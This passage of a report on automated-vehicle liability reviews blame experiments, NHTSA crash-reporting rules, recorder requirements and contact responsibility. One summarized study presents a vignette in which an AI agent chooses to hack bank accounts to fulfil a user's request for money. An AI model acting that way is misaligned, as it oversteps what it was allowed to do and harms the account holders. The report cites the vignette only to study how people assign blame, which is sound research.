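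If jurors divided fault in proportion to these ratings, the machine would bear about 44 percent in Study 1 and about 49 percent in the national sample. Even at 49 percent, an injured operator who sued the carmaker in Florida could recover nothing, because the operator's share would be just over the state's 50 percent threshold. The ratings are weak evidence of how jurors would divide fault, though, because participants rated each driver separately and never had to divide a fixed amount.

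Awad and Levine conclude that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers to improve cars with shared control, and that federal rules may have to do so instead. They point out that before the 1960s people blamed car crashes on drivers, and carmakers designed cars to protect their occupants only after the law forced them to. This history is a good reason to worry, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for a claim about juries. The claim also needs a standard for how much blame the machine deserved, which the ratings don't provide.

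The effect of driver type in Study 3, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, also deserves little weight. The early version of the paper reported no effect, and the published version reported a small one, of 3.6 points, after the team dropped participants' ratings of the car's programmer from the analysis.

### Drivers who had little chance to react

The human supervisor in Awad and Levine's vignettes could have swerved. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied whom people blame when the driver probably had no chance to avoid the crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online. In the vignette, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters an unfamiliar situation and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn fails to do so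 and the car crashes.

Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying attention, had looked away briefly to find a podcast, had spent minutes reading the news, or had let her mind wander for a shorter or longer time. Participants then rated how aware she was, whether she could have taken control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer each were.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control, but they still held the driver, Robyn, more responsible when she was distracted than when she was attentive. In the statistical model, the car scored about 65 points lower than Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. It made no significant difference whether she had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream. Participants also did not shift blame to the car or its maker when they thought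 she had little chance of avoiding the crash. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone predicts this pattern.

Whether blaming Robyn is unfair depends on what you think she agreed to. Many participants wrote that by choosing to use the car, she had accepted the job of supervising it, and some mentioned the manual. Beckers and colleagues answer that nobody can do that job well for long, since even trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot. They hadn't told participants about this research, and most participants had never driven a partially automated car, so expert testimony at a trial might change some minds. Still, the company writes the manual, so if outsiders use it to decide who was at fault, the company has some influence over how much blame its system gets.

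### Why other studies find more blame for the machine

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues found the reverse, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. Their vignettes also involved cars that a human supervises, but either the automation or the human caused each crash. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for crashes it caused than they blamed the human for crashes he caused. They also thought victims of crashes the automation caused should receive more compensation. Liu attributes this to stronger negative feelings about crashes that a machine causes.

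The number of errors explains part of the disagreement. Liu's participants knew that the machine had caused the crash, so they had no one else to blame, whereas in a missed intervention the human has also erred by failing to do his only job. But the number of errors can't explain all of it, because Awad and Levine found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine when only one of them had erred.

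The human's duty to supervise may matter as much. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine acted independently in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and blaming one lowered the blame they gave the other. Of these experiments, this set-up is the closest to the case of the driver who ran the red light, because he has no duty to watch the automated car. If the pattern carries over, his obvious offence would reduce the blame people give the software for braking late.

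A sense of professional duty may also affect whom people blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about an ambulance that needs no driver. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 named the crew on board, who would be their own colleagues and would not be driving, while eight named the system or its manufacturer. The survey was small and had no comparison group.

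How much people blame an AI agent depends a good deal on who chose the harmful act. In vignettes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user wants money and an AI system hacks bank accounts to get it. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants gave the AI 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI got 47 and the user 87. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks. Participants gave the human 94 points, 20 more than they gave the AI for the same decision.

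| Experiment | What went wrong | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine, missed intervention | Human and machine both erred | The human |
| Awad and Levine, bad intervention | Only the secondary driver erred | Whichever erred |
| Beckers and colleagues | The car asked for help and the driver failed to take over | The driver |
| Liu, as reported by the Society for Risk Analysis | Either the automation or the driver caused the crash | The automation, compared with a driver who caused a crash |
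| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine acted independently | Whichever broke a norm |
| Carro and Lagnado, user asked only for money | The AI chose to hack banks | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado, user ordered the hacking | The AI carried out the order | The user |

A developer can't assume that people will be lenient toward its system. When a supervised car and its operator both fail, the carmaker can reasonably expect the operator to get some of the blame. Developers can't expect this when an emergency braking system brakes for no reason, or when an agent breaks the law to complete an innocent request.

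### A developer that skipped the test

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story and showed each of two versions to about 80 people. In one version, the developer tested the AI before release, learned that it could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants' ratings of the developer's blame and causal role did not differ significantly between the two versions.

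This bears on Ramakrishnan's worry that a company is safer if it doesn't look for problems. If jurors punish a skipped test as harshly as an ignored result, a company gains less from ignorance than its lawyers might think. But the user ordered the hacking in the version with the ignored result and asked only for money in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Carro and Lagnado also told participants exactly what the developer had done. A real jury has to learn this from the evidence, and a skipped test leaves less evidence. The study also didn't include a developer that tested, found the problem and fixed it. A company would want to know how jurors treat such a developer before deciding whether to test.

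Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially the user who had asked only for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. Experiments that offer only a human and a machine to blame may therefore overstate how much blame the human would get at a trial where the developer is also a defendant. However, Beckers and colleagues included the manufacturer, and participants still blamed the driver most.

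### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

In some experiments, participants give a verdict, which is closer to what a company or its insurer wants to predict. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

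The team randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One condition didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that had either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. Brown University gives these results for the brain bleed.

| What mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
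| No AI in the case | Just over 56 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33 percent |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 percent |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario, but she lost the support of nearly a fifth of the jurors when an AI had caught it, compared with having no AI. Jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had agreed with the AI when they learned its false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing here" results that are wrong. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI gets everything right until told otherwise. He adds that people who know about its errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

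These results give hospitals mixed reasons to keep data. If an AI found the bleed, its stored output is excellent evidence for the patient, so a hospital worried about lawsuits might prefer not to keep it. But the AI's error rate helps the defence, so the same hospital has a reason to measure it or demand it from the company that sold the system. A developer that never measured the error rate has none to give the radiologist's lawyer. Only the radiologist was on trial, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would hold that against the developer or shift some of the blame to it.

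Bernstein and others followed this up in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, with 282 participants acting as jurors. This time the AI always flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist always missed it. In one version, he looked at the scan once, after the AI's alert. In the other, he first read it alone and then again with the AI's result. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he read it twice.

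Hospitals can act on this result. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study, said such information is vital to anyone deciding whether to buy an AI product, which workflow to require or whether to settle a case. The first reading is only useful in court if the radiologist can prove it happened, and AJMC (2026), the website of a managed-care journal, reports that Bernstein and Sheppard stressed careful documentation when they discussed the study. Fear of blame would then lead doctors to keep an extra record, as defenders of negligence rules would predict, but that record would cover what the doctor did and might do little to help an engineer understand why the AI was right or wrong.

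The evidence on radiologists is still narrow. According to AJMC (2026), the study's stated limits include that it can't predict real outcomes and that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality. Overlapping teams ran both experiments, and both used hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear days of testimony and have to agree with one another.

### An experiment on what developers log

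These participants all judged somebody else's accident. Their answers help predict the liability a developer will face, but none of these studies included a developer deciding what to log.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) comes closer to this report's question because it observed the people who might be blamed. At a German university in 2019, participants could do a task on another person's behalf or delegate it, some to a machine and others to another participant. Their pay depended partly on how others evaluated them. Those who delegated to a machine that then failed earned more than those who failed by themselves, but those whose human helper failed did not. Delegation was chosen by 56 percent of participants who could use a machine and 46 percent of those who could use a human. With about 75 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

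A similar experiment could test the claim about safety data directly. Engineers and managers who have handled real incidents would each run a simulated company for money. Unknown to them, the company's car brakes half a second late for crossing traffic. Before any crash, they choose between a cheap log that records only who was in charge and a more expensive one that also records where the delay occurred. After crashes happen, they decide whether to pay for an investigation, repair the software or publish what they found. Every crash loses the company a few customers, so they always have some reason to fix the fault.

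The experimenter would randomly assign one of four rules:

- The company pays for every crash in which its car makes contact, as under Wansley's contact responsibility.
- The operator or the other driver pays, whatever the log shows.
- The company pays only if its own log shows that the software braked late.
- The company pays unless its records show that it looked for faults and repaired them.

If participants buy the better log less often when a human always pays than when the company always pays, then shifting the blame is enough to make them look less. If they buy it even less often when the log can be used against them, then fear of evidence has a separate effect. If they buy it most often under the last rule, that would support the view that fault-based law leads to more safety data.

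The experiment would be expensive because it would need nearly 400 people under each rule to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 46 against 56 percent. A simulated company would also have no general counsel, and participants would not be risking their careers. A cheaper version would test only the fault label. Incident analysts would all receive the same crash file, with some cover sheets marked "other road user at fault", some marked "operator failed to intervene", and the rest unmarked. The experimenter would count how many analysts ask for the braking log and how many find the delay. A developer could run this on its own staff with old files, choosing crashes in which it already knows that the software braked late.

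## Crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles

A carmaker must report a US crash to NHTSA if its car was steering itself and someone was hospitalized, even if everyone agrees that another driver was to blame. NHTSA publishes most of what the companies send. These reports show what developers record about mixed incidents when the law requires it, whereas the experiments on blame did not observe developers handling real accidents.

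NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, in June 2021 and has amended it three times. Before then, timely crash notices were limited and differed from one manufacturer to the next, according to the agency's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order now binds 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and firms that run driverless fleets. The order does not apply to individual drivers, owners or independent dealers.

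### What goes on the form

A company must report a severe crash within five days of receiving notice of it. If its car is driverless, the company must also report a less severe crash by the fifteenth of the following month if the crash is likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The company must update its report on a severe crash only if it learns something new that affects one of nine listed items.

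NHTSA counts an automated car as involved in a crash if its steering, braking or speed contributed to another vehicle's collision, or if someone alleges that it did, even if the car touched nothing. If a driverless car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it hit each other, the company must report the crash, provided it is serious enough. Wansley's contact responsibility would not cover that crash, because the company's car made no contact.

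The report is a web form covering the vehicle, the road, how the car was moving, what it hit, the damage and injuries, and whether police investigated. The company also states whether the system was engaged, how it learned of the crash and what data is available. None of these items would show when the software recognised a crossing car. Only the free-text narrative could show that the car braked late.

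A company may claim three fields as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is built to handle). To hide part of a narrative, the company brackets the words and sends NHTSA its reasons. NHTSA can still read the bracketed words, but the public sees a redaction notice unless the agency's chief counsel rejects the claim.

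The order mainly governs what a developer discloses. It also partly governs how the developer classifies an incident, because the developer must state which kind of system was engaged. It doesn't require a car to record anything. The developer must pass on new information it receives but doesn't have to investigate to find more. Repairs fall under separate recall law.

### Why the window opens thirty seconds early

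The 30-second test for whether the system was engaged does not depend on who was at fault. A trigger based on fault would require the company to decide within days who had caused the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which responds to public comments on the order, explains that the definition of a crash is meant to limit companies' "subjective judgment calls." Companies must report on the basis of alleged facts, while the evidence is fresh.

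A rule that counted only systems running at the moment of impact would also avoid the question of fault, but it would miss many crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's supervised driving system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Under an at-impact rule, Tesla could truthfully have left such crashes out because a human was in control at impact.

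Where video was available, an attentive driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before the crash. Yet in the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A handover in the last second gave control to someone who hadn't reacted and could no longer do much. If a company treats that driver as the one who crashed, he becomes a moral crumple zone.

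This evidence does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, intervened in about half of the 16 crashes. Tesla recognises the problem, since its published safety statistics count a crash against Autopilot if the system switched off in the five seconds before impact, though five seconds may be too short.

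NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. A car with only cruise control running is at Level 1, which the order doesn't cover, so an at-impact rule would have excluded these crashes. Forty-three of them happened less than five seconds after the override. A five-second window would include those but could miss the other 12.

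NHTSA defends the 30-second window as allowing for the time a handover takes and for mode confusion, when a driver is mistaken about which tasks the car is handling. It adds that changing the window would make new reports hard to compare with earlier ones. The order also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. A remote operator's involvement doesn't appear to exclude a crash from the reports either. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a collision that was formally classified as a remote operator's but that Tesla still reported as an automated driving crash.

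A window this wide will inevitably include crashes unrelated to the automation. For example, a driver can take over calmly, drive for 20 seconds and then hit a parked car. NHTSA sorts these out afterwards. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and set aside 81 because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged, and 165 because another vehicle was at fault. The regulator still used fault to decide which crashes got attention, but only after it had the reports. If the duty to report had depended on fault, the company would have made that judgment before filing anything.

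The investigators also had grounds for blaming the drivers, who had responded too little or too late in about half of the 106 crashes they examined closely in the first phase. But NHTSA held that driver misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Most of the drivers who hit emergency vehicles had apparently passed Autopilot's attention checks, which suggested to the agency that the checks were too weak. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every model equipped with Autopilot, conceding that its controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

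NHTSA gathered reports of 510 of the 956 crashes through the order between August 2022 and August 2023, compared with 446 from all sources over the previous four and a half years, though Tesla also had many more cars on the road by then. This is decent evidence that reports filed without regard to fault can lead to a repair, although NHTSA also had Tesla's answers to its compulsory questions and tested the cars itself. The repair was meant to keep the driver supervising Autopilot attentive, and didn't require Autopilot to get better at detecting a stopped fire engine.

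### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and replaced NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). It kept the 30-second window but changed most of the related thresholds.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car (Level 2) | Death, trip to hospital, vulnerable road user involved, air bag deployment or tow-away | Death, trip to hospital, vulnerable road user struck or air bag deployment |
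| Driverless car, severe crash | Death, trip to hospital, vulnerable road user involved, air bag deployment or tow-away | Death, trip to hospital, vulnerable road user struck, air bag deployment or tow-away |
| Driverless car, lesser crash | Every other crash | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Deadline after a death, a trip to hospital or harm to a vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
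| Deadline after an air bag deployment or tow-away alone | Five days | Five days (tow-away for driverless cars only) |
| Lesser driverless crashes | Monthly | Monthly |
| Several companies connected to one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| A month with nothing to report | Company files a report confirming it | No report |

Before June 2025, the developer would have had to report the hypothetical crash at the red light within five days, because a truck towed the other car away. Now it would have to do so only if its own car were driverless. NHTSA says it kept the tow-away test for driverless cars because they have greater control over the driving. But a supervised car can brake late just as easily, and a tow-away was often the only reason NHTSA would have learned of such a crash.

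The new rule for minor driverless crashes also depends on who hit whom. A company must report a crash if its driverless car bumps a parked van and does $900 of damage, but not if a van bumps its parked car and does the same damage. NHTSA says it wanted to exclude crashes in which a stationary automated car was struck, because reports of minor damage had rarely helped its investigations. It accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it relies on more serious crashes, complaints and news reports to reveal such problems. The exclusion is a reasonable use of a small agency's time, but it makes reporting depend roughly on fault again, since people tend to blame the driver who runs into a stationary car.

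### The argument over burden

Companies had objected most to the one-day deadline. They told NHTSA that it forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, gave the agency no real benefit and made errors in the reports more likely. NHTSA largely agreed. Its follow-up often began several days later, and most companies contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes without waiting for the form.

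The objection to duplicate reports also had merit. Under the old rule, a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet company could each have had to report the same crash, and NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes confused its staff. Still, a second report can serve as a check on the first, and under the new rule the second company decides for itself whether its information is different enough to file.

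The cost of reporting looks modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, including one hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, which would take companies 19,208 hours in total, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. Labour would cost about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, was among those that questioned the estimates. It also asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, which NHTSA refused. Even if the true cost is several times higher, it is tiny compared with the cost of developing a driverless car, so the companies' objection about accuracy is stronger than their objection about expense.

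Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wants the order kept and strengthened. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it objects that companies can hide too much of the crash narrative, and says details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. It also thinks that a reporting duty which begins when a company has "notice" of a crash rewards companies for not finding out about crashes.

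### Crashes the company never heard about

A carmaker can collect data remotely from its cars and still be slow to learn of a fatal crash. Consumer Reports, citing the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes two such cases involving Ford's BlueCruise, a supervised system like Autopilot. Ford was already collecting data remotely to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. It learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when the Board's investigators contacted the company.

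This is the late-brake problem at an earlier stage. Ford had decided what data its cars would transmit, and left out the information that the reporting order depended on. Nothing in this account shows that Ford did this to avoid reporting crashes, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting them could make the same choice without violating the order. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can receive data from its cars, or monitor how they perform, to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that the definition isn't limited to data the car transmits.

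NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good remote data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Most supervised cars are privately owned, and an owner who does call may not mention that the system was on. A reader who ranks companies by the number of reports may therefore be ranking them by how well they detect crashes. Tesla detects crashes better than most companies but still misses many. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data only from crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. Air bags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report.

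The files also lack mileage. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have made or operate, or how far the cars have travelled, so anyone who computes a crash rate has to find the mileage elsewhere. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA refused requests to add mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to serve as a scorecard. It also declined to add near misses because of the extra burden, so an automated vehicle's half-second delay goes unreported if the other driver swerves in time to avoid a crash.

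### Late reports and blacked-out narratives

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports. Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

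That could well be true, but the letter NHTSA sent the next month shows how much work it takes to check. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 reports and asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. For some of them, Tesla had given its source as "Other: Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA wanted to know what each employee had done to discover the crash and when. It also requested a history of system outages since August 2021. Finally, it asked about complaints and warranty claims in which customers alleged a crash while Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, and which Tesla might never have passed on.

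A date of notice is something the company knows and the regulator has to reconstruct. The same goes for a claim that a database failed. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's explanation, the lesson is that an ordinary software fault can hold back safety data for months without the regulator knowing. If it doesn't, the sums at stake are large by the standards of reporting law. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. If every day of delay on 120 reports counted, Tesla would reach the ceiling in about six weeks. That may still not frighten a company of Tesla's size. (Cruise, a driverless-car company that left crucial facts out of its reports on one crash, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million.)

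Companies can legally redact crash narratives that they consider trade secrets. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, and in NHTSA's public files on the service that year, a redaction notice replaced the crash narratives. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless service, left its narratives public.

The difference matters to outsiders trying to work out whether the software, the operator or another party contributed to a crash, because the other fields seldom contain enough information to tell. Even NHTSA's investigators had video and data logs for only some of the 510 crashes reported under the order, and relied mainly on Tesla's narrative descriptions for the rest. When a company writes the main account of a crash and then withholds it from the public, other engineers can't learn from the crash and nobody outside the agency can challenge the account. A company may have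 an honest reason for a redaction, such as a sentence that reveals how its planning software works, but under the order companies are already asked to bracket only the specific words that need protection.

### The order in late 2026

The order is still in force. Its duties run from 24 April 2025 until April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces them. Because the order collects information from companies, NHTSA also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In May 2026, it asked the White House budget office to reinstate that approval for three years. By then it had received fourteen comments, most of which favoured extending the order. NHTSA kept the 2025 version unchanged and rejected a proposal to stop collecting reports on supervised cars, saying those reports had informed numerous investigations.

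A permanent rule is taking longer. *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, by the law firm Honigman, reported the agency's plan to propose one when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA was considering widening the range of reportable incidents and requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. It was still planning the rule in May 2026, and the law firm Sidley noted that the government's 2026 agenda still listed it. If the proposal keeps the mileage requirement, it will reverse the position NHTSA took on the order that spring. Until a permanent rule is in place, companies face requirements that the agency can rewrite fairly quickly, as it did in 2025, which makes it hard for them to build a logging system around any one threshold.

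### California counts takeovers

Some regulators have tried to collect evidence of failures before they lead to crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated cars to file a report within ten days of any collision that injures someone or damages property, however minor the damage. It has also long required them to submit an annual list of disengagements and the miles driven.

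A disengagement happens when the system detects a failure and hands over control, or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. For each one, the company reports the cause and who or what initiated it. The rule is one of the few that require records of near misses, and it treats an operator's successful rescue as information about the system. If the person in the invented car had braked in time, the federal order would not have required a report, but the same rescue in a California test car could have been recorded as a disengagement.

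The word "requires" is a problem because the company decides whether safety required a takeover or the driver was just being careful. A strict company reports more disengagements than a lax one with the same software, and newspapers used to rank companies by these figures. Test routes also differ, and a company can improve its figures by driving on empty roads. California doesn't count a Level 2 system as autonomous, so the rule doesn't cover supervised cars that customers own, and a developer can put millions of them on the road without reporting any takeovers.

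The department's proposed revision of April 2025 would replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving. Companies would also report hard braking and cars immobilised in traffic. A sensor can measure hard braking, so the count depends less on anyone's opinion of why the operator stepped in. However, the count is a poor guide to late braking at red lights, because software that reacts too late may stop the car hard or not stop it at all.

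California law sets more requirements for the log than the federal order does. Before the public can use an automated car there, its maker must certify that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode, and the data must be kept for three years. With that data, an engineer can probably find out when the crossing car came into view. California regulates part of the log and much of the disclosure, but lets the company classify its own takeovers under the old rule and decide how deeply to investigate them.

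### Recorders that log who was driving

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. It requires each car to have a data storage system that records severe failures, detected collisions, and when the automation switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre.

The recorder's log is close to ideal for settling a dispute about a handover. If the system issued a takeover demand at 12:00:05 and the driver took the wheel at 12:00:09, the log shows both times and neither side can dispute them. But the recorder keeps time only to the second, so it could not show a half-second delay. It also doesn't record when the cameras detected another car or what the software expected that car to do. With speed and braking data from a separate crash recorder, an engineer could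 see that the car braked late but not why.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. People with a claim arising from the accident can obtain it. Lawmakers wanted a way to check a driver's claim that the system was to blame, and they chose data that allows this while recording little about anyone's movements.

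When Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, it required much more data. The vehicle's keeper must store data including speed, acceleration, weather conditions, software status and outside commands after accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves and interventions by the remote supervisor. These vehicles have no driver to blame, and the data required for them is more useful to engineers. One country's legislation can't prove that removing the driver led to the broader requirements, since lawmakers also had other concerns about driverless vehicles.

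The rules for these recorders set a minimum for what the developer must log and, in Germany, govern some of what others can demand to see. A developer may also log the braking software in detail. But for cars with a driver, the required minimum is almost exactly what a company would want to log if it expected to argue about whether the operator was at fault. The rules leave the company to classify the incident, investigate the software and decide what other findings to publish.

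### British inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concentrates on the investigation. Each self-driving car has an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. A person ready to take over generally can't be prosecuted for the driving while the self-driving feature is on, unless they ignore a request to take control for too long. Companies that give false or misleading safety information, or withhold information the law requires, may be committing a crime.

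The Act also lets the government appoint inspectors of automated-vehicle incidents. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to hand over information. Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents in this way.

In the case of the late brake, an inspector could accept that the other driver had run the light and immediately examine the half-second delay in braking. The company could not close the inquiry by reclassifying the file, and the inspector could request test results without first proving negligence. Of these designs, this one best addresses the developer's choice of whether to investigate, because the inspector can also make that choice. The inspector's findings can also reveal information the company would have withheld.

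The inspectors can recommend repairs but not order them. A separate regulator can order repairs by sending the company a compliance notice or suspending its authorisation. Detailed regulations and the conditions of each authorisation largely determine what the car must log. Inspectors will also have to choose which cases to investigate. The company will probably still handle most minor collisions itself, using its own categories to decide whether an engineer looks at them.

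The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so for now the evidence for it comes from aviation and railways. The scheme will apply to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The supervised car at the red light would not be covered, because under British law the person watching the road would still be the driver.

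## Crashes blamed on the other road user

When a driverless car crashes, somebody else has usually made the bigger mistake. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied US crash reports on Level 4 cars, including test cars with a safety driver. Of the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, they judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23. If developers treat the other 136 as someone else's responsibility, they will learn little from most of their cars' crashes.

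### A repair the developer won't pay for

Wansley (2021) argues in *The End of Accidents* that the most advanced automated vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones caused by other people's errors. He thinks the law gives companies too little reason to improve, because comparative negligence lets a company pay less, or nothing, when the other driver was careless. Contact responsibility, which remains a proposal, would instead make the company pay for any crash in which its vehicle made contact. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on liability for self-driving cars, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, so state law and ordinary tort rules still determine who pays.

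Suppose that crashes started by other drivers cost $5 million a year across a developer's fleet, counting everybody's losses. Better software for predicting what other cars will do would cost $1.5 million a year and prevent $3 million of those losses. Society would be better off with the software, since the total cost, including the software, would fall from $5 million to $3.5 million. The developer's own costs depend on what share of the losses it has to pay.

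| Developer's yearly cost | Pays 20 percent of losses | Contact responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Without the improvement | $1.0m | $5.0m |
| With the improvement | $1.9m ($0.4m in damages, $1.5m for the software) | $3.5m ($2.0m in damages, $1.5m for the software) |
| Decision | Declines | Builds |

If the developer bears 20 percent of the losses, the improvement saves it $0.6 million in damages, which is less than the improvement costs. Under contact responsibility, the saving is $3 million. The improvement pays for itself only if the developer bears at least half of the losses, and under a threshold like Florida's, the developer would often bear none of the other driver's losses.

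The share also affects what a crash log is worth to the developer. Suppose the developer doesn't yet know how to prevent these crashes. Logging them in detail and replaying them would cost $0.4 million a year and give its engineers an even chance of discovering the improvement. Under contact responsibility, the improvement is worth $1.5 million a year to the developer after its cost, so an even chance of finding it is worth $0.75 million, which is more than the logging costs. At a 20 percent share, the logging is worth nothing because the developer would not adopt the improvement even if its engineers found it. As in Shavell's model of testing, information has value only if it might change what the firm does.

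A different kind of log would still save the developer money. If a record of the traffic light and the other driver's speed cut the developer's average share from 20 percent to 10 percent, the developer would save $0.5 million a year. A record of the car's own braking delay could raise that share. Comparative negligence therefore gives a developer much more reason to record what the other driver did wrong than how its own car could have responded.

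The example overstates the problem. A developer that pays 20 percent of the losses will still make any improvement that costs less than 20 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. The cost of writing software also stays roughly the same as a fleet grows. With two and a half times as many cars, the improvement would prevent $7.5 million of losses, and the developer would break even on it. Growth doesn't help in the same way if the improvement is a sensor that the company has to buy for every car.

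### What contact responsibility might cost

Other drivers may take less care if somebody else always pays for crashes. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models a road on which people choose how carefully to drive, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and a lawmaker chooses how to divide losses under comparative negligence. In its simulations, drivers could become less careful if they thought the roads had become safer. The paper also cites earlier models in which drivers reacted more slowly and followed more closely as automated cars became common, and pedestrians stepped out in front of the cars because they trusted them to stop.

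These results come from models rather than observed traffic, and the carelessness appears in them even though careless drivers pay a share of the losses. A driver who runs a red light in front of a robotaxi also risks injury and a fine, regardless of who pays for the damage. In the example, crash costs would have to rise by 75 percent to cancel the benefit of the new software. That figure excludes harm to other road users, whom drivers might also cut off once they got used to doing it to robotaxis.

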